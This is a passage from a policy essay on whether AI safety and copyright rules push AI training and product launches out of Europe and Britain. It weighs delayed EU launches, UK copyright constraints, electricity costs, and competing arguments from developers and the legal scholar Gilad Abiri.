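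Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite a survey of about 800 European manufacturers in which those under the emissions trading system were more likely to say they would consider downsizing in response to future carbon prices. A later study of French manufacturers found that regulated companies cut their emissions by 8–12% without reducing employment.

### Products that reached Europe late

Delayed products are much easier to find than departing companies.

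| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay | Main reason reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 4 months | Questions from Ireland's data-protection regulator |
| Anthropic's Claude website | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | No detailed explanation |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | March 2025 | 5 months | Competition law |
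| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months | No detailed explanation |

In 2024 Meta withheld some of its open-weight models from companies based in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. The withheld models could process images as well as text.

These cases show that developers will hold products back from a market as large as the EU, at least for a while. They provide very little evidence about safety testing, because they all came before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. The companies that gave a reason mostly cited privacy or competition law. Some delays may also have had ordinary causes, such as the need to add languages.

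A list of delays also leaves out products that arrived on time. OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe and the United States on 7 August 2025, five days after those duties took effect.

A broader survey has similar limits. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research by ACT, a trade body for small technology companies, in which nearly 60% of developers in the EU and the UK reported delayed launches. More than a third said they had to remove or downgrade features to comply with regulations. ACT has an interest in such findings, and the figures don't show how long the delays were or which rules caused them.

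### Where companies train their models

British copyright law is an example of a rule tied to the place of development. A company generally needs permission to copy protected works for commercial AI training in Britain. But the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the applicable law is that of the country where the copying happens. A company can therefore avoid the cost of complying with British law by training a model in the United States, under more flexible rules, and still offer it to British customers.

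The UK government knows of no frontier models being trained in British data centres. But people in Britain, including many researchers, help develop frontier models that are trained abroad, and this work contributed about £2 billion to the UK economy in 2024.

British companies' share of notable AI models fell from about 11% in 2010–14 to 3% in 2020–24 and zero in 2025. Copyright law is probably not the only reason, as the government says that energy costs and a lack of computing power may also have contributed. The government also considers that current copyright law effectively prohibits this kind of training. Two months of safety tests would be a much smaller burden, so the copyright case is better evidence of what happens after a ban than after a modest safety rule.

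The British government assessed an option that would require developers offering models in Britain to have followed British copyright law wherever they trained them. This would remove the advantage of training abroad. But the government warned that some foreign developers might delay releasing their models in Britain or leave the market if licences cost too much compared with what they could earn there.

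Electricity prices can matter more than safety rules in deciding where to build. A 100-megawatt data centre running at full power all year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours. If power is €50 cheaper per megawatt-hour in another country, moving there saves about €44 million a year, slightly more than the whole compliance cost in the earlier example. A one-gigawatt site would save ten times as much.

Governments can still push data centres away. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019, mainly because of their electricity use, and began to allow them again in 2022. Developers built many across the border in Johor, Malaysia. The pause probably caused some of this growth, though Johor's cheaper land and power also contributed. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that taxes on data centres will have a similar effect unless several governments adopt them together.

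### The developers' warning and Abiri's reply

OpenAI told the British government in its *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025) that investment in AI infrastructure would go to countries whose rules encourage AI development, and that skilled workers would move to where models are trained. It said American copyright law had made possible its planned $500 billion investment in American data centres. More broadly, it warned the US government that "regulatory arbitrage" would move AI development to places with little oversight.

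The copyright part of this warning fits the British evidence quite well, but the part about talent fits less well. OpenAI says in the same document that it chose Britain for its first foreign office in 2023 partly because of the researchers and engineers there, although Britain's copyright law was already strict.

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that good regulation can speed up innovation. For example, companies in a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision raised 15% more funding. The typical drug review time in the United States fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after the country introduced fees to pay for reviews and made later reforms. Abiri also cites a review of 58 studies as evidence that environmental rules encourage innovation.

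The drug example suggests that a regulator with enough staff can reduce the cost of delay, which gives companies less reason to leave. Some of Abiri's other evidence is weaker. IBM's report of faster data checks describes the company's own management, not the effect of a law. The survey in which investors wanted clearer rules covered digital assets such as cryptocurrency. Innovation is also a separate question from location, since a rule could lead to better technology and still push some training abroad.

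Abiri accepts that badly designed rules do harm, and gives the example of American banking reforms that raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year, with small banks bearing a disproportionate share. Abiri and developers could therefore both accept that an expensive rule tied to the place of training would drive some work away. They disagree more about how often safety rules fit that description.

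Surveys suggest that regulation is only one of several reasons start-ups consider moving. About one in three British AI start-ups say they are considering a move, according to the UK government's assessment. More than a quarter mention better funding and access to a larger market, and just over a tenth mention regulation.

### What to measure

Nobody publishes a reliable record of where companies train large models, so researchers cannot calculate leakage for AI. Projects that never start are even harder to count. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2026) uses the term "regulatory flight" for an organisation's decision not to develop a technology in a region with stricter rules, but does not estimate how often this happens.

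The AI Office could ask providers to report confidentially where they trained each model and how much computing power they used. Researchers could then check whether the EU's share of training fell more at companies covered by the strictest duties than at other companies, as Dechezleprêtre and colleagues did for emissions. To calculate leakage, researchers would also need to estimate how much extra training the rules caused abroad.

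Relocation is hard to test in Europe, mainly because few leading developers train models there. A change in British copyright law would be a better test. If Parliament allowed commercial training on protected works and companies still trained no frontier models in Britain three years later, copyright was probably not the main obstacle. Parliament is unlikely to change the law soon, because in March 2026 the government dropped its preference for a broad exception that would have allowed training unless copyright owners opted out.

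Release dates are much easier to collect. For every major model since 2023, researchers could record when it became available in the United States, the EU and Japan, and any reason the developer gave for a delay. If the typical delay in the EU rose from zero to 60 days after August 2026 while the delay in Japan stayed the same, European enforcement would be the most likely cause. Market shares before and after the delays would show whether customers waited for the late models or switched to others.
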